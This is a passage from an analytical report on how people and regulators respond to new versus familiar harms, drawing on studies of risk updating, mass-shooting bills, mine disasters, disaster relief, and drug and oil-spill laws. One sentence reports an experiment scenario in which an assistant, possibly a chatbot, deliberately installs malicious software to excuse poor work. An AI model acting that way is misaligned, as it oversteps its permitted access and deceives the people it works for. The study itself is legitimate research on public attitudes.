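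The updated estimate also depends on exposure, meaning how much people use the system. If the first case of the new harm came after a million uses instead of 1,000, the updated estimate would be about 0.0000011, roughly ninety times lower than the prior, so a first injury would be reassuring about the rate. Kousky and colleagues note that observers often don't know how many trials an event came from. With AI, the company usually has that figure but the regulator may not, and without it the regulator cannot tell whether to be alarmed.

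A year without a rare event should change an estimate of its risk less than an occurrence would. *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of someone with a Beta(10, 90) belief about terrorism, which implies a 10 per cent chance of a major attack each year. After fifteen years without an attack, her estimate should fall only to 8.7 per cent. By the same logic, a regulator who suspends a product after a first incident has little reason to relax after a few quiet months, unless many people are still using similar systems or the company has fixed the fault.

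### Whether people update this way

Some experiments find that ordinary people come close to Bayes' rule. In *Dinner with Bayes*, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2015) asked people online to estimate their risk of food-borne illness before and after telling them about the average consumer's eating habits. Most revised their estimates in line with the rule. However, food poisoning is a very familiar risk, and the participants had received general information rather than news of an outbreak.

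Virgin risks, events people never imagined, are a harder problem because people have no prior for them. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is that people who discover a new possibility should reduce the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. Someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow before hearing of hail should still think so afterwards. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that found no systematic departure from this. The proposal does not specify how much probability the new possibility should get, which is the quantity people are thought to exaggerate.

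*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard talk and discussion on whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less, as Bayes' rule would predict for people with more prior information. But the audience had chosen to attend, and they heard arguments rather than news of an incident.

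### Fear and the neglect of probability

People who have a sound estimate of a risk may still not use it. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described vividly, they offered about the same amount to eliminate a risk as to eliminate one ten times higher. In another experiment, the payment people wanted for facing a painful but harmless electric shock did not differ between a 1 per cent chance and certainty. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this probability neglect. They argue that public pressure leads governments to do the same, and discuss shark attacks, terrorism and alar, a chemical that farmers used on apples.

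Other evidence for this kind of effect is mixed. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, found that people preferred an emotionally appealing prize to money when the chance of winning was low, but preferred the money when winning was certain. In one version, with 40 participants, 70 per cent chose a film star's kiss over $50 at a 1 per cent chance, but only 35 per cent did at certainty. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the finding, with more than 7,000 participants, and marks it as failed. The difference was tiny and ran the other way. That attempt tested the kiss but not the electric shock. In *Money does not stink*, people gambled with real unpleasant smells and with matched sums of money, and were less sensitive to probability with the smells. People probably give probability less weight when an outcome disgusts or frightens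 them, but it would be rash to assume that they ignore it altogether.

Probability neglect depends on how frightening a harm is, regardless of whether it is new. This is another reason to compare new incidents only with repeated ones that did similar harm.

### Misremembered estimates

After a surprising event, people can also believe that their estimate of the risk has not risen. In autumn 2013 Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed 910 American adults. They asked whether respondents considered the risk of a terrorist attack higher than, lower than or the same as they had before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then asked the same about the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Hardly anyone had foreseen either attack, so a careful observer's estimate should have gone up both times. Only 33 per cent said "higher" about the 2001 attacks and 39 per cent about the marathon bombing. The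 other 68 and 61 per cent showed what Viscusi and Zeckhauser call recollection bias, remembering their earlier estimate as at least as high as their current one. Only 21.5 per cent avoided the bias on both questions.

These people may have updated too little, or they may have remembered being more worried than they had been. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody had recorded their earlier estimates. Some may also have thought that better security had reduced the danger, though Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that it could have offset such a large surprise.

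People who showed the bias on both questions were about 10 percentage points less likely to support profiling airline passengers, after allowing for how many deaths they expected. They were also less supportive of measures such as surveillance cameras. The bias therefore works against the overreaction that the virgin-risk conjecture predicts. After a first AI incident, an official who is sure that everybody always knew it could happen will see less need to change anything.

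People can misremember their earlier estimate of a risk and also overestimate the risk now, but the overestimate is hard to show. The median respondent expected foreign terrorists to kill 100 people in attacks on aircraft over the next 12 months. Anti-US attacks of all kinds killed far fewer Americans in 2002 (27) and 2003 (35), but a 3 per cent yearly chance of another attack with 3,000 deaths would by itself justify an estimate of 90.

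### Learning from reports and from use

The contrast between new and familiar harms could also come from how people learn about them. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments in which some participants read the odds of a gamble and others learned them by pressing a button and seeing what happened. Given a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, most people who read the odds took the certain loss, as if they gave the rare event too much weight, while most people who learned by sampling took the gamble. When the rare outcome had a probability of 5 per cent or less, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

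Most people learn of a first AI incident from a news report, so they may give it too much weight. An agency that uses the same tool every day learns mainly from experience, most of which is uneventful. If a tool fails once in 100 uses, an office that has used it 50 times has about a 60 per cent chance of never having seen a failure. Staff who have seen no failures could be complacent simply because their sample is small, even if they update their estimates without bias. Published failure rates would then help them more than reminders to stay alert.

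People can become more alert to a danger after a similar one has harmed them, but they relax after false alarms. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans stopped worrying about them because no attack followed. South Koreans responded quickly to Covid-19, however, which many observers attribute to their bad experience in 2015 with MERS, another coronavirus.

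### Accidents as signals

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people can react strongly to a small accident because of what they think it reveals about the future. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) observed that a train crash can kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand railways. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a warning of worse to come. His main example was Three Mile Island, which he regarded as enormously costly to society, though Baumgartner and Jones argue that the nuclear industry had lost its political protection before the accident. Slovic's *Ripples in a pond*, from the same year, was an early step towards models that companies could use to forecast which accidents would turn into industrial crises.

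Reacting to an event's signal value can be quite sensible, because an unfamiliar technology has a short record and one accident ought to change estimates of its risk more than it would for a familiar technology. The reaction is mistaken when people draw conclusions about systems that have little in common with the one that failed, and several experiments suggest that they do this with AI.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Some were told that an algorithm had made the decision, others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.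 A nationally representative sample and a sample of technology workers showed similar gaps in related cases. Participants thought algorithms were more alike than people are, and telling them that the systems differed widely removed the effect.

Four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones, which the researchers attribute to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants were told about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. When the assistant had no name, a chatbot's misconduct lowered opinions of chatbots in general about as much as a human aide's lowered opinions of aides. When the assistant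 had a name and participants were asked about all AIs or all humans, only the AI's misconduct lowered opinions of the whole group.

A regulator who shared this tendency might restrict a whole industry because of one company's fault. Whether that would be a mistake depends on the technology. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy or build their systems separately, so one system's failure is weak evidence that another will fail. But many chatbots run on the same few models, so a flaw in one may well exist in several. The experiments measured reactions to one failure at a time, so they do not show whether the tenth failure has less effect than the first.

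The kind of mistake also matters. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people treat an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy as strong evidence of how well it performs overall, and tests this in laboratory experiments. If so, a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word could damage people's confidence in its medical advice, even if the two abilities are barely related.

People sometimes hardly blame the machine after a crash. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) considers crashes in which a partly automated car and its human supervisor both fail to act, such as when neither a Tesla nor its driver braked for a truck turning across the road. Blame shifted towards the human, and the paper warns that the public pressure that drives regulation might therefore be lacking. Its data suggest that people might overreact to crashes in a different kind of car, where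 a human drives and the machine intervenes wrongly. Both kinds of crash were new, so this evidence suggests that novelty alone does not reliably predict how the public will react.

### The defence of dread

People fear dread risks, rare events that kill many at once, more than continuous risks that kill as many people over a longer time. This fear can lead to harmful choices. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal road crashes increased. But Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that the stronger fear is reasonable because a sudden disaster can do more damage to a population than the same number of deaths spread over time.

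One study compares a disaster that kills five young adults at once with a disease that kills one in each of five periods, each in a population of 40. Both populations end up the same size, but the disaster removes people sooner, along with the children they would have had, and by the study's measure 20 more people-years of life are lost. The study also simulates a population of 160 and the United States population of 2010, comparing the immediate loss of part of one age group with the same losses spread over ten years. In the American simulations, the sudden loss is worse for every age group, most of all for children and young adults. In the smaller population, the difference is weaker for older victims and sometimes reversed.

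This argument supports reacting strongly to large, concentrated losses of life, whether or not they are new, but it gives little support for a strong reaction when a first AI incident injures one person. It also depends on the continuous risk ending. Bodemer and colleagues introduce the problem by comparing an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills ten a year for ten years. If the ten deaths a year never stop, then even without counting unborn children, they will have taken as many years of life as the disaster by the nineteenth year, and more from then on.

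## Statistical studies of official responses to rare disasters and routine harms

Even if people dread a sudden loss of life more than a slow one, officials may not treat the two differently. Several teams of economists and political scientists have therefore used records of bills, inspections, relief payments and speeches to count what officials did after dramatic events and after routine ones. None of these studies concerns AI, but they cover far more cases than any history of famous regulations, and they include events that prompted no official action.

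An event's drama and its novelty are easy to confuse in this research. Drama is how sudden, concentrated and visible the harm is, and most focusing events are very dramatic. An event is novel if the public did not already know about that type of harm. The plane crashes Kingdon discussed were dramatic but familiar, whereas the first time a software error cost somebody a benefit payment, the harm was new but undramatic. The common claim about AI regulators is about novelty, but most of the statistics are about drama.

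### Bills, laws and votes after mass shootings

More than 30,000 people a year die from gunshots in the United States, over half of them by suicide. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) compiled a list of mass shootings from 1989 to 2014. It covers shootings that killed at least four people other than the attacker, excluding family killings and those connected with gangs, drugs or other crime. These shootings caused about 0.13 per cent of gun deaths. The researchers also collected the 20,409 firearm bills introduced across the 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

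A difference-in-differences study compared the change in the number of gun bills introduced in a state after a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Nobody can predict where a mass shooting will happen, so any difference between the two is probably due to the shooting. In the year after a shooting, a state's legislators introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by a further 2.3 per cent. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned imaginary shootings to states at random.

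Luca and colleagues also estimated that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. This is a ratio of two estimates, and the smaller one is close to zero. In the fullest version of the model, the coefficient is 1.427 for mass-shooting deaths and 0.011 for ordinary homicides, with a standard error of 0.048 on the second figure. The data are therefore compatible with a homicide coefficient anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.11. At the top of that range, one mass-shooting death would count for about 14 ordinary ones, and at zero the ratio would be undefined. Luca and colleagues call the estimate imprecise. They add that the victims of the two kinds of killing differ, so legislators may be responding partly to who died.

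Most of the bills failed, and which laws passed depended on the party in power. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115 per cent in the year after a mass shooting, though the average state passed only one such law every four years. Texas, for example, expanded a programme that trains school staff to carry weapons after a shooting at Santa Fe High School. States with Democratic legislatures showed no significant change. Laws tightening restrictions did not increase significantly except after shootings that killed ten or more people, a finding based on only 11 observations. The results on whether laws loosened or tightened restrictions cover just 37 per cent of the laws enacted, mainly because the two people who classified each law disagreed about nearly half of them.

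Luca and colleagues decline to call any of this an overreaction. They suggest that on issues where politics is usually deadlocked, a shocking event may allow changes that people already wanted. Their data could not show whether the response was excessive, because a count of bills does not measure what the bills would cost or how many deaths they would prevent.

Individual legislators seem to change their positions much less. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used votes on gun bills to score 1,864 legislators in six states between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 (most permissive) to 1 (most restrictive). They compared legislators whose districts had a mass shooting with others in the same state and, across 28 shootings, found no change on average. In California, where the data were best, the estimated effect was −0.023 with a standard error of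 0.066, so a modest shift in either direction is still possible.

The average may hide differences between shootings. Support for gun control rose among the affected legislators after the 2021 Atlanta shootings and fell after the 2019 El Paso shooting, but each of these estimates comes from only one or two legislators. Many legislators also could not increase their support because they already voted for every restriction. Chen and Kappelman interviewed five current and former California legislators who had represented affected districts, and most described themselves as responsive. Their voting records did not support this, and affected legislators did not sponsor more gun bills on average either.

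The two studies are compatible because Luca and colleagues compared whole states, while Chen and Kappelman compared legislators within a state. A shooting that influenced everyone in a legislature equally would not show up in Chen and Kappelman's results. Chen and Kappelman attribute the lack of change mainly to party polarisation. Legislators may be freer to change their minds about AI harms on which the parties have not yet taken fixed positions.

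### Coal-mine disasters and single deaths

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) estimates what the official response cost, which the gun studies do not. It covers American underground mines from 2000 to 2014. In that period, five disasters, each with at least five deaths, killed 68 people. Another 227 miners died in accidents that killed one to three people each.

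The researchers looked at how a disaster affected other mines in the same state, leaving out the mine where it happened. In the second year after a disaster, these neighbouring mines produced 11 per cent less coal per hour of work. Their rate of less severe accidents fell by 18 per cent and their death rate by 80 per cent. To compare costs and benefits, the researchers expressed both in dollars per hour worked:

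- Deaths avoided: 0.26 per million hours, at $6.5 million each, comes to $1.69.
- Less severe accidents avoided: 7.93 per million hours, at $30,000 each, comes to $0.24.
- Lost output: a mine would need 12.1 per cent more hours of work to produce as much coal as before, which at $40 an hour comes to $4.84.

The benefits add up to $1.93, so the lost output cost 2.51 times as much as the safety gain was worth. The $6.5 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. It is the midpoint of a range from $4 million, which would make the ratio 3.8, to $9 million, which would make it 1.9. The safety gain would match the cost only if a life were valued at about $17.7 million.

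Other weaknesses could bias the estimate in either direction. Death rates at the neighbouring mines were already unusually low in three of the eight quarters before a disaster, so the 80 per cent fall is probably exaggerated and the true ratio higher. But the researchers removed the five disaster mines from their sample, so the estimated benefits exclude any reduction in the chance of another disaster. Disasters caused almost a quarter of all deaths in the period, but five are too few to show how large that missing benefit is.

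Even if the response was excessive, the regulator does not seem to have caused it directly. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, did not inspect the neighbouring mines more or impose higher penalties on them. It would have needed a bigger budget from Congress to increase inspections widely. The mines appear to have become more careful on their own. Census data on four of the disasters show about 280 more coal-mining managers in the state two years later. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that owners feared public outrage and harsher penalties if they had an accident of their own. AI companies could likewise hold back a product after a competitor's incident, and that loss would not appear in any count of official actions.

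The agency did respond to single deaths. In the year after a death, inspections at that mine rose by 31 per cent, from an average of about six a quarter to about eight, and fines rose too. In the second year, less severe accidents fell by 14 per cent, while productivity and the rate of severe accidents did not change significantly. At surface mines, inspections also increased after a death, but accidents did not fall.

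This is evidence against the idea that officials ignore familiar harms. Deaths in mines had been happening for more than a century, yet the agency still responded to individual deaths by acting at the mine concerned. The response had no detectable effect on further deaths, so it may have been too weak, but deaths at any one mine are so rare that the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

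The comparison between states also leaves out nationwide changes, such as new federal laws. Congress passed major mine-safety laws in 1952, 1969 and 1977, each after a disaster that killed more than 75 people but was not the first of its kind.

### News coverage and disaster relief

The gun and mining studies cannot easily separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the harm itself, because worse events get more coverage. In the gun data, an extra hour of evening news coverage was associated with 13 per cent more bills, but the shootings with the most coverage also killed the most people. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) separates the two effects in a study of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent of these disasters, and American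 television networks covered about a tenth.

Their method relies on news broadcasts having a fixed length. A flood during the Olympic Games is less likely to get on the news, though the Games make no difference to how badly the victims need help. Their second measure of competition for airtime was the number of minutes networks gave to the top three stories each day. If disasters get less relief when there is a lot of other news, coverage must be affecting relief decisions.

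Disasters during the Olympics were less likely to make the news and less likely to receive relief, by about 5 percentage points in each case. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the busiest periods for news had to kill about six times as many as one during the quietest. Two storms in India a year apart illustrate the effect. One killed 250 people, appeared on American television, and received relief. The other killed 278 but struck on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta, and received neither coverage nor relief.

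Averaged over all disasters, television coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that would make the news only on a quiet day, the estimate was about 70 points, with a standard error of 25. Coverage made little difference for very large disasters, which got relief anyway, or for very small ones, which rarely got it. If regulators respond to AI incidents similarly, publicity will matter most for incidents of moderate severity, where officials could reasonably either act or wait.

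News coverage depended heavily on the type of disaster. After controlling for the number of people affected, country and date, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on the news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew a lot of coverage from abroad, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures drew less.

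American officials, however, often sent relief for droughts, a slow, familiar harm, even though television covered fewer than 5 per cent of them. Thirty per cent of droughts received relief, slightly more than the 27 per cent for volcanoes. Droughts were much deadlier on average, so this does not show that their victims got enough help. The relief was modest, since an ambassador could release only $25,000 at first for most of the period, and faster relief for televised disasters was not necessarily excessive. More often, the problem was that relief failed to reach people whose disaster got no coverage.

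Politicians have a further reason to prefer visible action after an event to prevention beforehand. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared government spending with American election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They concluded that governments therefore invest too little in preparedness. If so, governments would underreact before a disaster even if they responded proportionately afterwards.

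### Whether repetition weakens the response

If the common claim is right, attention should also fall as a harm becomes familiar. One comparison in DeLeo and colleagues' study of outbreaks comes close to testing this. For each of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, they counted how often members of Congress mentioned new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and how often the *New York Times* wrote about them, then related both counts to the number of human cases worldwide.

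Repeated Ebola outbreaks in Africa, excluding the 2014 epidemic, caused more than 5,000 cases and had no detectable effect on Congress or the newspaper. Avian influenza, a new threat to people in the 2000s, never infected more than 120 people in a year, but about eight extra cases in a quarter were associated with 37 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. (The researchers report 32 per cent because they read the model's logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.) On the face of it, Congress cared far more about a new disease than about a recurring one.

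These diseases differ in more than novelty. Experts feared that avian influenza would become a global pandemic, and by early 2006 it had reached people in Turkey. The Ebola outbreaks stayed in Africa, where, according to Eisensee and Strömberg, a disaster had to kill about 45 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of American television coverage. The 2014 Ebola epidemic was also a repeat, but it was much larger and reached the United States and Europe. It significantly raised coverage in the *New York Times*, but its effect on mentions in the *Congressional Record* was not significant. All of these results measure discussion, not binding action, and the data on Covid-19, which had by far the largest effect, cover only nine months.

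Hurricanes are a cleaner example of a recurring harm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, compares Google searches, which measure public interest rather than official action, for 18 hurricanes: six before the Covid-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower in the second and third groups. The researchers attribute the decline to the volume of information and misinformation during the pandemic, and to political polarisation. They do not argue that people had seen too many hurricanes, and the design could not show this because it compares periods of time, not a first storm with a tenth. Six storms per period is also a small sample, given how much a storm's strength affects attention. In the 2010s, a category 5 hurricane attracted several times as much attention as a category 1 that did the same damage.

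Some evidence suggests that repetition can increase attention. Eisensee and Strömberg tested for "disaster fatigue" and found instead that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered a disaster of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, researchers compared pairs of similar events of which only one had set off a media storm (a sudden burst of very heavy coverage lasting at least a week), and found that similar items in recent news help to fuel such storms. Both findings concern short intervals, so they fit O'Donovan's result that disasters close together in time may have a cumulative effect.

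The gun data support the same conclusion over a longer period. Mass shootings were already familiar in 1989, when the data begin, and the 15 per cent increase in bills is an average over 169 of them. Three of the five that got the most television coverage happened in 2011 and 2012, more than two decades later. These shootings were also unusually deadly or had a prominent victim, so they do not show that repetition itself raises interest. But a harm can evidently stay newsworthy for a long time if each new case is dramatic enough.

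Attention to a disaster may also leave people's opinions unchanged. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the United States in 2024, but it did not change people's views on climate change or their willingness to vote for politicians who favour stricter climate policy, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026). Officials therefore cannot count on public demand for new rules after every widely reported disaster.

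### First events compared with later ones

Sorting the events in these studies by both drama and novelty shows how little of the evidence concerns first cases.

| | First known case | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | A few new diseases, such as SARS and Covid-19 | Mass shootings, mine disasters, most earthquakes and storms |
| Undramatic | None | Ordinary gun homicides, single deaths in mines, most droughts |

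Most of the comparisons are between the two cells on the right. They show that a dramatic event often draws more attention per death than a routine one, and sometimes more official activity. They cannot show whether the first event of a given kind gets a stronger response than an equally dramatic repeat, as the virgin-risk conjecture and the common claim about AI regulators both imply, or how officials treat a new but undramatic harm. The only study that weighed costs against benefits measured the behaviour of mining companies, so the claim that officials overreact to new harms remains untested here too.

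Researchers could in principle test the effect of novelty directly by listing every event of a given type in date order and checking whether an event's place in the order predicts what officials did next, after controlling for the size and visibility of the harm. Mass shootings would be a reasonable place to start, by comparing each state's first shooting in the data with its later ones. That would test novelty only within a state, since people there would already have heard about shootings elsewhere.

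The main obstacle for AI harms is that each type has only one first case. Suppose a researcher identifies 20 types, and officials take binding action after 50 per cent of the first cases but only 30 per cent of the hundreds that follow. With 20 first cases, the standard error on the 50 per cent figure is about 11 percentage points, so the 20-point difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if officials really were much more likely to act on a new harm. Adding more types would help only if they were truly distinct.

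## Case histories of earlier technologies

Judging whether a response was proportionate requires knowing what officials knew when they made the decision. Histories of single cases often record this, while counts of bills and inspections do not. Scholars of regulation keep returning to the same few cases, and tell some as the story of a disaster that produced a rule and others as the story of ignored warnings. A common claim is that AI regulators react strongly to new kinds of incidents and neglect recurring ones. These cases support that claim less well than they first appear to, because the disaster that produced the rule was rarely the first of its kind, and some of the ignored warnings concerned an entirely new danger.

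### Elixir sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the law did not then require toxicity tests. More than 100 people died within two months, many of them children with sore throats.

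The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard of the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide on 14 October. It put almost its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). It could seize the product only because the label was wrong, since "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none. If the manufacturer, Massengill, had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to act. Massengill's owner pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding and paid a fine of $9,300, according to the FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*.

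A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had by then been in Congress for five years. The public outcry led Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, eight months after the deaths. The FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* adds that the outcry also reshaped the bill's provisions on drugs. The new section required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

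Untested drugs had caused harm before the elixir. In 1937 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded the public that dinitrophenol had been causing deaths and blindness for several years and still was, that cinchophen, a painkiller, had killed people by damaging their livers, and that thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned others. The FDA had also put together an exhibition of dangerous products that the law allowed. None of this had led Congress to pass the bill. This fits the claim that repeated harms go unanswered, but it does not show that novelty made the difference, because the elixir also killed faster, killed more children and came from a single company that the press could name.

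*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic", because animal tests often fail to show what a drug will do to people. That is a serious objection to relying on animal tests in general, but a weak one to the 1938 rule. A few animal tests would have revealed that the product that prompted the rule was poisonous, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol, the poison in it, could damage the kidneys.

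### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of children were born with missing or shortened arms and legs. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey used the power Congress had created after the elixir deaths to refuse approval, because the company's evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. But the company had already handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, and 17 affected births followed.

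Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on drug prices and misleading advertising in 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced his main bill, which became the 1962 drug law. The bill had little to do with thalidomide at first. Wilbur Cohen, who managed legislation for the federal health department, recalled in an interview that it was "problem number 37" at the time, well behind schools and health insurance for the elderly (*Wilbur J. Cohen*, National Library of Medicine, 1974). According to the interview's introduction, Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide.

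Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive a bill that he thought was losing momentum, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. On 15 July Morton Mintz told Kelsey's story in the *Washington Post*, and in October Congress passed the bill unanimously. So an advocate who already had a proposal partly created the event, a more active role than Kingdon's image of an opening window suggests.

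Before passing Kefauver's bill, Congress dropped most of its measures on price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts, and added provisions that the FDA had drafted. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main ones. Companies could no longer start selling a drug because the agency had failed to act within 60 days. Trial participants had to give informed consent. Manufacturers had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, although nobody had disputed that thalidomide worked as a sedative.

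Economists' criticism has focused on the requirement to prove effectiveness. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, summarises the best-known estimate, published by Sam Peltzman in 1973. Peltzman projected from earlier trends that, without the law, companies would have introduced about 41 new chemical compounds a year after 1962, but they introduced only 16. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and he tried to allow for that by looking at how drugs' sales held up as doctors gained experience with them. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

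There were other possible reasons for the decline. The easy discoveries of the 1950s might have run out, safety testing was becoming more expensive, and thalidomide had frightened drug companies and doctors regardless of the law. To address these, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, where the same influences were at work. New drugs in the United States fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain. Fear after thalidomide should have been at least as strong in Britain, where many more affected children were born, so it explains little of the American decline.

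His estimate of the value of avoiding harm is weaker. Losses to Americans from unsafe drugs had been small before 1962, but partly because Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market, and a few ordinary years are little evidence about rare disasters. The FDA also had reason to think that many existing drugs did not work. It reviewed about 3,400 products that it had approved for safety alone, and by 1984 had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use, leaving about a third that had not passed, according to figures in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*.

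Some drug researchers, cited in an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, believe that thalidomide would have passed the tests required under the 1962 law, because the usual strain of rodent would not have shown the birth defects. MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023) reports that Congress had been about to regulate medical devices, but put them aside to deal with drugs and did not return to them until 1976. A cost-benefit study of the drug law would not count injuries from pacemakers during that delay.

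### Oil spills and the Oil Pollution Act

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. The law that followed had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years, as Birkland noted, and oil kept spilling throughout that time. Walter Jones chaired the House committee that had approved a bill in every Congress since 1975. His *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989) describes the earlier failures, so readers can compare the spills with what Congress did.

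| Spill | Million gallons | What followed in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon*, off Britain, 1967 | 29 | Together with Santa Barbara, a 1970 law making spillers liable for clean-up costs |
| Santa Barbara, California, 1969 | 0.7 | As above |
| *Argo Merchant*, off Massachusetts, 1976 | 8.5 | The House passed a comprehensive bill, but time ran out after the Senate passed a different one |
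| *Amoco Cadiz*, off France, 1978 | 68 | A fund for spills from offshore drilling only |
| Ixtoc I well, Mexico, 1979 | 125–140 | The House passed a bill again, but negotiators dropped it from the final law on toxic waste |
| *Exxon Valdez*, Alaska, 1989 | almost 11 | Comprehensive law in August 1990 |

Neither the size of the spill nor its novelty decided the outcome. The oldest disasters produced a modest law, and the last one produced the strongest. For most of the period, the obstacle was whether federal law should override the states' own liability rules and clean-up funds. Other disasters also diverted Congress from oil spills. In 1980, pollution from buried chemicals at Love Canal, New York, turned its attention to toxic waste, and the resulting law took over the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund".

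On 16 March 1989, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, Jones introduced the bill that eventually passed, according to the timeline in NOAA's *30 Years Ago*. Even after the spill, the bill took 17 months to pass. Crow (1990) reported in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that the two chambers were still trying to reconcile their versions in June 1990, and thought that new accidents off New York and Texas might push them to agree. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous final vote to the *Exxon Valdez* together with three other spills that happened within 24 hours of one another. The repeated spills helped to pass the law, which agrees with O'Donovan's finding on disasters that come close together.

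The stalled bills had dealt with liability and compensation, but the most disputed part of the Act requires oil tankers in American waters to have double hulls. Congress adopted this requirement before the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published its comparison of 17 tanker designs. The council found that no design was best in every kind of accident but that double hulls were among the best value (*Oil & Gas Journal*, 1991).

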